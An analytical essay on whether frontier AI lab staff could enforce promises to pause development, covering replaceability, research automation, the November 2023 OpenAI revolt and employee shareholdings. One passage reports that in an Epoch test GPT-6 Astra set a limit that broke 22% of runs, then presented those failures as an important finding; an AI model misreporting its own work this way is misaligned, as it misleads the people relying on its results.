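Companies make their own restraint depend on what their rivals do. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since it would mainly change who was in front. This condition does not depend on what Anthropic's employees want. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

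Governments can overrule a company. In June, the White House shut down two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by imposing export controls. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had told them about. Dario Amodei had tried to explain to them why he saw no need to withdraw the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June and Anthropic restored access worldwide the next day.

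Officials started this halt without help from Anthropic's researchers, but they were stopping a product that anyone could see and test. They might not learn about a training run unless an employee told them, which would make it harder to stop.

### Replacing one person

When a researcher resigns, the company loses the work that goes undone until it finds a replacement, and then whatever the replacement does less well. For a typical engineer both losses are small, because a company with hundreds of good applicants can hire someone nearly as capable, who will know the code within a few months. The company would lose much more from a long pause.

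The loss is larger when the person who leaves has rare knowledge. Suppose a researcher is one of three people who understand why the company's largest training runs sometimes fail, and she learned it from four years of failures that nobody wrote up. The company can't hire anyone who already knows this. Until her two colleagues have taught someone else, each failure takes longer to fix while thousands of expensive chips stand idle, so her resignation alone could delay the next model by weeks.

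Skilled researchers can therefore be scarce as a group even if a company could replace almost any one of them. That scarcity alone would not let staff enforce a pause. Enforcement would require either people like the researcher in this example or so many ordinary engineers leaving at once that the company could not replace them.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic fits the third view. Two months after he resigned in protest, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*). But Coxon had joined only earlier that year, according to The State of AI, so he had little time to become hard to replace. Much of the work on the new model may also have been finished before he left, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have come out sooner if he had stayed.

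Better evidence would come from inside the companies. If a company fills a departed employee's post within weeks and the project stays on schedule, the employee was replaceable. If the project slips further than similar projects that lost nobody, or managers abandon it, the employee probably knew something that others did not. Resignations are an imperfect test because people often leave when a project has finished or is already going badly. Unplanned absences, such as those caused by sudden illness, would be more informative because they depend less on how the work is going.

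### Choosing which demands to grant

Staff ask for many things, and executives can grant the requests that suit them. If employees made ten demands and the chief executive granted the three she had planned to adopt anyway, outsiders would see three successful campaigns, although staff had changed nothing. She might welcome the campaigns, because they would let her present her own plan to investors as a concession to her researchers.

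The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 may be an example of staff having little independent influence. Altman has said that OpenAI helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Executives had also already taken a similar position. In early June, Anthropic called for the means to slow or pause frontier development. A few days later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier development, according to The Next Web. When staff asked the US government for something similar in July, they weren't asking their employers to accept anything new.

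The order of events doesn't show who persuaded whom. Executives may have heard these arguments from their own researchers for years before publishing them. *When AI builds itself* credits about twenty people with feedback, including Holden Karnofsky. And if an executive adopts a demand because it is convenient, staff can quote it back to her later, when it has become harder to keep to.

Demands that executives disliked are therefore a better test of staff influence. Google's managers had wanted the Project Maven contract but chose not to renew it after staff protested in 2018, which is hard to explain if executives grant only what they already favour. But the contract was a small part of Google's business, whereas a long halt to training would interrupt an AI company's main business. If executives granted small demands but refused many as large as a halt, staff would have some influence,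 but too little to enforce a pause promise.

### When AI can do the strikers' work

Even researchers who are hard to replace today may lose their leverage as AI takes over their work. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative, and its leaders had put the share at 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code. According to Amplifying's *claude code*, Anthropic's prospectus later gave a figure of over 90% for September, though it may not measure quite the same thing as the 80% figure.

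OpenAI reported progress on research as well as coding. On 6 September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of work in its research organisation for every workday by humans. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

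Safety researchers may not be exempt. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

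A strike works by making the employer lose more than it would by giving in. Suppose staff stop work to demand a halt that would set the company back ten weeks. If nothing gets done without them, the strike does the same damage in ten weeks. If AI agents and the remaining staff can keep up 60% of the usual pace, the company loses only 40% of a week's progress each week, and the strike needs 25 weeks to do that damage. The strikers go without pay all that time, and some will go back to work.

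A few people who refuse to strike could also direct many AI agents. In April, one Anthropic engineer oversaw Claude as it made more than 800 fixes for a recurring type of error. The engineer estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

AI may also make a strike harder to organise. One Anthropic employee recalled that colleagues used to do each other small favours constantly, such as getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster, the employee said, but "each of these is a lost bid for human collaboration". At OpenAI, fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. People who rarely need each other's help may know fewer colleagues they would trust with a plan to walk out.

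OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to automate more of their research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. If they are right, staff who mean to enforce a pause promise in 2028 would do better to secure binding terms before then, while a strike would still hurt their employer.

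### Evidence that skilled staff still matter

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work to test how far models can do without people. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

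In an earlier round in October, Epoch marked each piece of work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's, and the two best models met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

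A company whose researchers had walked out would have fewer people to catch a mistake like that, and might spend weeks building on it. OpenAI's own data also suggest that agents still need human help. In the six months before its September post, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

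Agents also struggle when they have to gather information from colleagues. In SWE-CoWork, a November study, researchers placed 11 leading models in a simulated software company where 26 colleagues, also simulated, held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The best agents passed about 63% of the tests of their code but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). An engineer who knows what each team needs may therefore be harder to replace than one who only writes good code.

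These results do not rule out a company continuing its work through a strike. Epoch's tasks included designing graphics and planning research projects, while a frontier developer does far more coding, which the models are better at. Such a company may also have stronger models than it has released. It would only need to make enough progress to outlast the strikers, even if some work fell below its usual standard. Epoch has already handed part of one job, making basic charts, to AI.

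A company-wide holiday would be a more direct test, because a week off like OpenAI's in 2025 interrupts work much as a short strike would. A company could compare how many useful experiments its agents finished during such a week each year to learn how much work staff could still stop by leaving.

### Why a share of code is not a share of power

The 80% figure does not show that Anthropic's staff have lost 80% of their leverage. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, 80 for writing code and 20 for deciding what to build and checking the results. If AI does the coding in almost no time, the project takes about 20 hours and the company moves five times as fast. But the company still cannot finish anything without the people who make those decisions and check the results, and if they stop work for an hour, they now delay five times as much work.

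Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. The company has an automated reviewer, but estimates that this tool would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Reviewers who refused to approve changes could therefore slow the company considerably, unless executives were willing to accept more failures.

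Research judgement may also remain scarce for longer than coding skill. Anthropic studied 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. By April 2026, its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers who usually choose well are therefore still hard to replace, even if Claude writes all their code.

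Automation could therefore leave fewer essential people, each with more leverage. If 100 people share the deciding and checking equally, each can delay about 1% of the work. If the company comes to rely on only ten of them, each can delay about 10%, and ten people can agree on a joint threat more easily than 100 can. The other 90 would have very little bargaining power.

However, executives would choose the ten. They could pick people who share their views, pay them enough to stay, and make some of the decisions themselves. OpenAI stresses that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems. Some of those people, including Pachocki, are already executives, so some of the leverage that other researchers lose may pass to the leaders they would need to persuade.

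## The November 2023 revolt at OpenAI

Between 17 and 21 November 2023, OpenAI's employees forced their board to reinstate the chief executive it had just dismissed. The board had not ordered a pause, so the revolt is only indirect evidence of how staff would respond to one. But it is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer's staff threatening to leave together, and people who took part have since explained their actions under oath.

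The directors had the legal power to do what they did. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it added a for-profit company in 2019 to attract investors, the non-profit's board kept control. According to Fortune, employees and investors had to agree in writing that the founding charter "always comes first".

### Five days in November

On Friday Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, told Sam Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. Fortune (2023) reported that the board publicly justified the dismissal by saying Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers quit the same day.

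Executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back, while the directors looked for other leaders. In an October 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Sutskever recalled one such attempt, a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Sutskever told staff that night that Altman would definitely not return, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

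Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, had meanwhile prepared an alternative. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). On Sunday Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them.

The staff letter appeared on Monday. Sutskever signed it and wrote on X: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Other employers were already trying to recruit his colleagues. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune, 2023). Investors were looking for legal ways to make the board reverse its decision, but the directors were still refusing on Monday night, according to The Irish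 Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The board gave in on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Staff had asked for the whole board to resign, but Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, stayed on.

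### What staff wrote and how many signed

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the letter in full. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman's new group at Microsoft, and then, more firmly, that they would do so "imminently, unless all current board members resign" and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and appointed two new lead independent directors. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd for those seats, and Taylor later became chairman.

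They also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's leadership team that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever's deposition supports this accusation. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. He said Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, replied that it would be consistent with the mission. He thought she had put it even more directly.

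Published counts of the signatures vary widely, mostly because people kept signing all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 on Monday morning and more than 700 by the afternoon. Between those two counts, Silicon Republic described a copy of the letter with 599 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725" on Tuesday, probably from an older count. Some early reports also put the workforce at 700, which overstated the share who had signed at that hour. Out of 770 employees, the highest count is 97% and the morning count is about 65%.

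### What the board was trying to do

The directors didn't halt any training run or release, and neither their announcement nor the staff letter mentioned a pause. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Toner testified that the board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single event. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). At the same trial, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

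Some of Altman's alleged misrepresentations concerned safety. Murati testified that he had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). A board that can't trust its chief executive's account of safety reviews would also struggle to know when its conditions for a pause had been met. Staff, however, were reacting to a change of leader that the board had barely explained, so their signatures aren't evidence of what they thought about the pace of development.

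The 2023 directors wanted OpenAI to continue under a different chief executive, which it could not do without its staff. If they had wanted to stop development instead, a mass resignation would have done much to bring that about. Toner's remark about the mission makes sense on this reasoning, since a non-profit founded to make AI safe could in principle achieve more by closing its company than by keeping it open.

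Microsoft's offer undermined that reasoning. The same people would have continued the same research at a much larger company with no non-profit board above them, and Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, as Luciano-Adams reported. A board that orders a pause therefore has to consider both whether its researchers would leave and where they would go. If another company can take in the whole team, a walkout moves the work outside the board's control.

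Directors would also have to agree on how much damage to the company a pause would justify. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that it definitely would not have done so in November 2023. He was the only OpenAI scientist left on the board, and by Monday he had changed sides.

A board with good evidence of danger might do better than this one did. Sutskever had prepared a 52-page document on Altman's conduct for the directors, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), but the letter's signatories complained that they had asked for specific facts and never received written evidence. Sutskever also admitted he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Directors who ordered a pause because of a failed safety test could show staff the results. Some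 safety researchers would probably find them convincing, so the board would face a divided workforce instead of a united one.

The revolt also changed who would decide on any later pause at OpenAI. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, left the board. Nadella testified that he had mostly proposed general business leaders to replace the departing directors, because "I didn't think the challenge was safety". According to GeekWire, he said Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and the board could have ignored it.

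### Why staff signed

Loyalty to Altman best explains the resignations on Friday. Brockman and the three researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so resigning was a real sacrifice. Loyalty explains the letter less well, because Murati and Sutskever both signed it, although Sutskever had wanted Altman removed for at least a year and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in his document. The slogan that employees repeated on X that Monday was "OpenAI is nothing without its people", with no mention of Altman.

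Murati and Sutskever both testified that they had feared for the company. Murati said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Their accounts are believable because neither was protecting Altman's reputation, but both were executives recalling events from more than two years earlier, and saving the company is a flattering reason to give for changing one's mind. The danger also came largely from the staff. Employees who expected their colleagues to go to Microsoft had good reason to think OpenAI would collapse, and each new signature strengthened that expectation.

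Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money. Thrive Capital, and possibly other investors, were to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a tender offer due to end at the start of December. Employees had not yet been paid, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. One employee later told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

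But a mass move to Microsoft would have ended the share sale too. Money can explain the threat only if staff thought they would never have to carry it out, or if they expected Microsoft to make up the loss. There is some evidence for both. Wccftech relayed a former employee's claim that the move was a bluff, and several of the people Business Insider interviewed had not wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. Microsoft had also promised orally to match their pay, though some doubted it would, according to Best of AI.

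Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included, as the technology writer Siegler noted. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged in court having offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. It is unclear how much ordinary employees knew about these sums when they signed. By Lightcap's figures, Sutskever's stake was worth about $4 billion, but he testified that he had not been worried about losing it that weekend.

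Pressure from colleagues probably accounts for some of the later signatures. Some employees told Business Insider that they felt pressed to sign, and The Irish Times reported that staff had pushed Sutskever to change his position over the weekend. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI. Later signers could therefore see that the letter had the support of the woman who had run the company until the night before. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been watching which way the wind blew without realising that she was deciding it, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reported.

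By Monday evening the few people who had not signed the letter stood out, and they might soon have had Altman as their boss again. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Still, about 500 people had signed by Monday morning, when holding out was less conspicuous. Without a secret ballot, there is no way to know whether the rise from 500 to 747 reflected growing pressure or just the time it took for the letter to reach everyone.

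Employees' fear for the company is almost impossible to separate from fear for their shares, which would have been worth little if OpenAI had collapsed. Together, these fears best explain why so many people signed the letter so quickly. Loyalty may have mattered most to the people who acted first, while those who signed last may have responded mainly to pressure.

Of these motives, fear for the company or for a share sale would usually lead staff to oppose a pause. Staff loyal to a chief executive might accept a pause he ordered but fight one the board imposed on him. Pressure from colleagues could favour either side, depending on which first gathered a few hundred signatures, including some from senior staff.

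### Why the threat worked

On Monday night the directors were prepared to test whether employees would quit, but a day later they backed down. Microsoft's offer is the best-documented reason. Toner testified that it "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more power to demand his job back. Employees who accepted it would have kept their teams and the boss they were asking for, without having to look for work. The directors had no way of knowing how many of the 747 were bluffing.

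Nadella, by contrast, said he offered the jobs because employees were already planning to leave en masse and he didn't want recruiters to pick them off. If both witnesses are right, the staff's anger prompted Microsoft's offer, which then made their threat to leave believable. This fits the view that staff win when powerful outsiders want the same thing, but it also suggests that staff can help bring those outsiders in. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

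The employees' demand that the board bring Altman back was easy to understand. The board could meet it in an evening, and whether it had done so would be clear. The additional demands about board seats left room for compromise, so the agreement could go through with D'Angelo still on the board.

Staff also had leaders who were already organised. The signatories described a leadership team that had negotiated with the board "around the clock", so executives handled the talks while employees threatened to resign. Altman was available to return at once. Employees in most revolts have to find a spokesperson and agree on a replacement for whoever they want to remove.

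The signatories said only that they would act "imminently", but the board was under other time pressure. OpenAI's customers were contacting Anthropic and other rivals, recruiters were approaching its researchers, and the share sale was due to close within about two weeks. Each day of delay hurt the company, and the directors had nothing to gain by waiting.

### What supporters of a pause would have

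Suppose instead that employees threatened to leave because their chief executive refused to halt a training run after the company's own conditions for a halt had been met. They could probably find other jobs. Salesforce and the AI start-up Inflection were recruiting OpenAI's researchers within days of Altman's dismissal, and rivals would be at least as eager now. But a rival would mostly want them to build models, the work they had asked their own company to stop. Safety researchers could move more easily without contradicting themselves. No company has an obvious reason to spend $25 billion taking in a whole workforce that wants to slow down, whereas Microsoft wanted to keep the work going.

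Employees who wanted a pause would need more preparation to agree on a single demand, because they would first have to settle which work should stop and when it could restart. They would do better to ask for something as easy to check as Altman's return, such as a halt to training one named model until an outside evaluator confirmed that the promised safeguards were in place.

Staff trying to enforce a pause promise would have more trouble finding a leader. In 2023 the executives sided with the employees, and Murati, whom the board had replaced as interim chief executive the day before, was the first to sign the employees' letter. Staff enforcing a pause would usually be opposing their executives, so they would need a senior researcher willing to risk her position, or a director who agreed with them. If the chief executive wanted to pause and investors wanted to replace him for it, staff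 who supported the pause would have a leader, as Altman's supporters did.

A planned release or the start of a large training run could serve as a deadline if staff knew the date in advance. Once the run started, they would lose this advantage, because each day of delay would help the people who wanted to continue.

If a board imposed a pause over its chief executive's objections, employees who opposed it would have a much easier time. They could follow the chief executive, ask the board to lift the pause, and point to the daily cost of idle computers and lost customers. They might also find an investor willing to employ them all, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

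## Employee shares as a financial stake in continued development

Fear for their shares was probably one reason so many OpenAI employees signed the November 2023 letter, and shares in AI companies have become far more valuable since. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of its equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees probably own much more than recent recruits. How much these shares incline employees to oppose a pause depends on when they can sell, how much they have already sold and what they plan to do with the rest.

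### How shares gain value and become cash

Until a company goes public, its share price is set mostly by funding rounds. Suppose a company has a billion shares, priced at $400 each in its last round, and a new investor buys 100 million newly issued shares at $600 each. An employee's 5,000 shares are now worth $3 million on paper, up from $2 million. The company's valuation has risen by a larger percentage, from $400 billion to $660 billion, because it includes the newly issued shares.

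Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, according to *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026). The Next Web reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by June. An employee who joined in 2025 could therefore have become rich on paper within a year without being able to spend any of that wealth.

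An employee who wants to turn shares into cash needs a listing or a tender offer, in which the company decides who may sell, when and how much. After a listing, a lock-up restricts the employee's sales. The law firm Cooley's model prospectus text, *Shares eligible for future sale*, also makes sales by existing shareholders subject to the company's insider trading policy. In general, an employee who has learned of an unannounced pause, or of a failed safety test serious enough to cause one, cannot lawfully sell on the basis of that information. The people who first know that a pause is likely may therefore be the least able to protect themselves from the financial loss.

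### Staff share sales in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has let its staff sell increasing amounts of their shares. In a late 2024 sale, each participant could sell up to $10 million of vested stock, and current employees had priority over former ones if too many people wanted to sell, according to Fortune (2024).

In October 2025 more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. For many people who had joined after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, this was the first chance to sell shares. OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million per person, and about 75 people reached it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 would have received about a third of the money, leaving the others with roughly $8 million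 each on average. The Decoder attributed the higher limit to a request from investors, while Moneywise mentioned top researchers and engineers frustrated that they could not sell more. Both explanations may be right.

In February 2026, Anthropic began letting current and former employees sell shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. Investors were ready to buy as much as $6 billion worth, but staff sold less than that because many preferred to keep their shares, according to SightsIn Plus. Some may have expected a better price after a listing, and the company's valuation did roughly quadruple by November.

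The most recent large sale was in August 2026, when OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reported that OpenAI used its own money, whereas outside investors had bought the shares sold in earlier rounds. A company that pays for these sales itself might find it hard to hold another during a long pause, when it would want to save cash.

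### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Trading opened the next day at $111.50, and the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Anyone who valued their shares at the opening price had a 21% paper loss after three trading days, even though development had not paused.

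The lock-up for most holders lasts up to 180 days but could end early, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter 2027 results. The seven co-founders have a lock-up of up to 365 days, though some of their shares could be released after about 180 days.

Anthropic's current and former employees and consultants, together with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price. An earlier version of the filing limited these sales to 10% of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). More shares become eligible for sale on 15 December, on two dates in January and on 2 February, but these releases also cover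 other kinds of shareholder. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

OpenAI's staff will have to wait longer to see the company go public. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told them in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). In September, Altman linked the delay to concerns about AI safety, according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). The latest plan is to list in the first half of 2027.

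OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors may have become more cautious because of the partial pauses in August, the company's losses or the fall in other AI shares. Even the lower valuation is well above the $852 billion at which staff sold shares in August.

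### What a pause would cost one employee

An employee who has $4 million in vested shares and will vest another $2 million a year for three years has a total stake of $10 million at today's price. If a pause permanently cut the price by 30%, she would lose $3 million before tax, assuming she stayed until everything vested and the company did not give her extra shares to compensate.

If she had sold $2 million of her vested shares before the price fell, she would lose $2.4 million on the remaining $8 million. If she had sold nothing but had pledged 80% of the original $10 million to charity, including shares yet to vest, she would lose $0.6 million on the $2 million she kept, and the charities would lose the other $2.4 million. If she had pledged 80% of only her vested shares, she would still lose about $2 million herself.

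Her company could also lose value by not pausing, for example if it went ahead with a model it should have held back and the model caused an incident that cut the share price by 60%.

| What she did beforehand | Her own shares at risk | Her loss from a pause | Her loss from an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Sold $2 million | $8 million | $2.4 million | $4.8 million |
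| Pledged 80% to charity | $2 million | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |

In every row, the incident costs her twice as much as the pause. If the pause would prevent the incident, it leaves her better off financially only when the incident would otherwise be more than 50% likely. Selling or pledging shares doesn't change that threshold, but it reduces the money she has at stake, so her other reasons for supporting or opposing the pause count for more.

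A threshold of 50% is high enough that an employee who put the chance of an incident at 25% would think the danger serious and still be financially better off if work continued. But the threshold depends on how much the pause lowers the share price. If a two-week halt cut the price by only 3%, employees would be financially better off accepting it to prevent any incident with a probability above 5%. The financial case against a pause is therefore much weaker for short halts, such as those at OpenAI in August, than for a year-long one.

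Resigning would cost her more than the pause would, because she would forfeit the $6 million that has not yet vested. She might accept a pause that cost her $3 million but still be unwilling to quit if her company refused to pause. Another employer might make up the loss, but the employers that could most easily afford to are rival developers.

### How the incentive changes around a sale

Employees have the strongest financial reason to oppose a pause just before they sell. If the woman in the example expects to sell $2 million of shares next month, a pause announced now would cost her $600,000 on those shares, but the buyers would bear the loss from an incident next year. She therefore gains by delaying the pause for a few weeks, even if she thinks an incident is likely eventually.

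During a lock-up she can't pass the risk on like this. If her shares stay locked until May, an incident in March would hurt her at least as much as a pause that month, so she has some financial reason to support safeguards that would prevent an incident before she can sell. The co-founders have a longer lock-up, which should give them this reason for longer. But once a company has listed, staff can watch the share price every day, and a fall they can do nothing about may make them resent whoever caused it.

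Once an employee has sold her shares, she has less to lose from either a pause or an incident, and she may feel freer to object. With $2 million in the bank, she could support a family for years while looking for other work, so a manager would have more reason to believe her threat to resign over a broken promise. This is the best argument that employee wealth could help enforce pause promises, and it suggests that large tender offers might make a workforce harder to control.

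But savings also make it easier to leave quietly, because an employee who no longer needs a salary can retire. Employees also rarely cash out completely. The employee in the example would still have $6 million left to vest after selling all her vested shares, and companies often give valued staff new shares before the old ones finish vesting.

### Evidence on what shareholding does to staff

Research outside AI gives some support to the idea that owning shares discourages employees from speaking out. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) studied companies that had misstated their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. The companies chose how many options to grant, so something else about them may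 explain the difference. Accounting fraud is also easier to recognise as wrongdoing than a decision to keep training a model.

Some employees of AI companies have spoken out despite large shareholdings. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI down when the company's buyback was either still to come or nearly complete. While Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, Evan Hubinger publicly gave his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, and Jacob Coxon resigned and gave up his equity. These people would have waited a few months if money had been their only concern.

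However, most of them risked much less than they would have by demanding a pause at their own company. The July statement asked for coordination across the industry, and Hubinger stayed in his job. Coxon gave up more, but he had joined only that year and probably had few vested shares.

Employees also continued to complain after Anthropic listed. Shortly after the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The week after the listing, Axios reported on disputes over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen interviews. Some researchers thought that companies should halt all new model training, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026). The sources were anonymous, as we might expect of people with millions of dollars in locked-up shares, but they may have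 been more worried about losing their jobs or breaching confidentiality.

Many Anthropic employees kept their shares in the February tender offer, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that they were preparing to enforce a pause. Anyone who expected a long halt, or who wanted savings to be able to resign over one, had good reason to sell. Those who kept their shares stood to lose more from a pause. They may simply have judged, correctly, that the price would rise.

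OpenAI announced its partial pauses about a week after reports of its August buyback. Employees who had just sold shares had less to lose from a pause, so the sale may have reduced any opposition. But the company had been preparing the buyback since March and used the valuation from that month's funding round, so the timing could easily be a coincidence. We also don't know whether employees who sold reacted differently from those who didn't.

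OpenAI's two-year holding rule allows a better test of whether wealth makes people more independent. Employees who had received their shares just over two years before the October 2025 sale could become rich that month, while colleagues who had received theirs slightly later could not. The two groups probably had similar jobs and opinions, so if those who could sell were more likely to sign the July statement, object internally or resign over safety in the following year, the money was probably the reason. OpenAI has the records to check this. An outsider could attempt a rougher version using public signatures and the dates when people joined.

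### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or if they signed it and then broke it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024).

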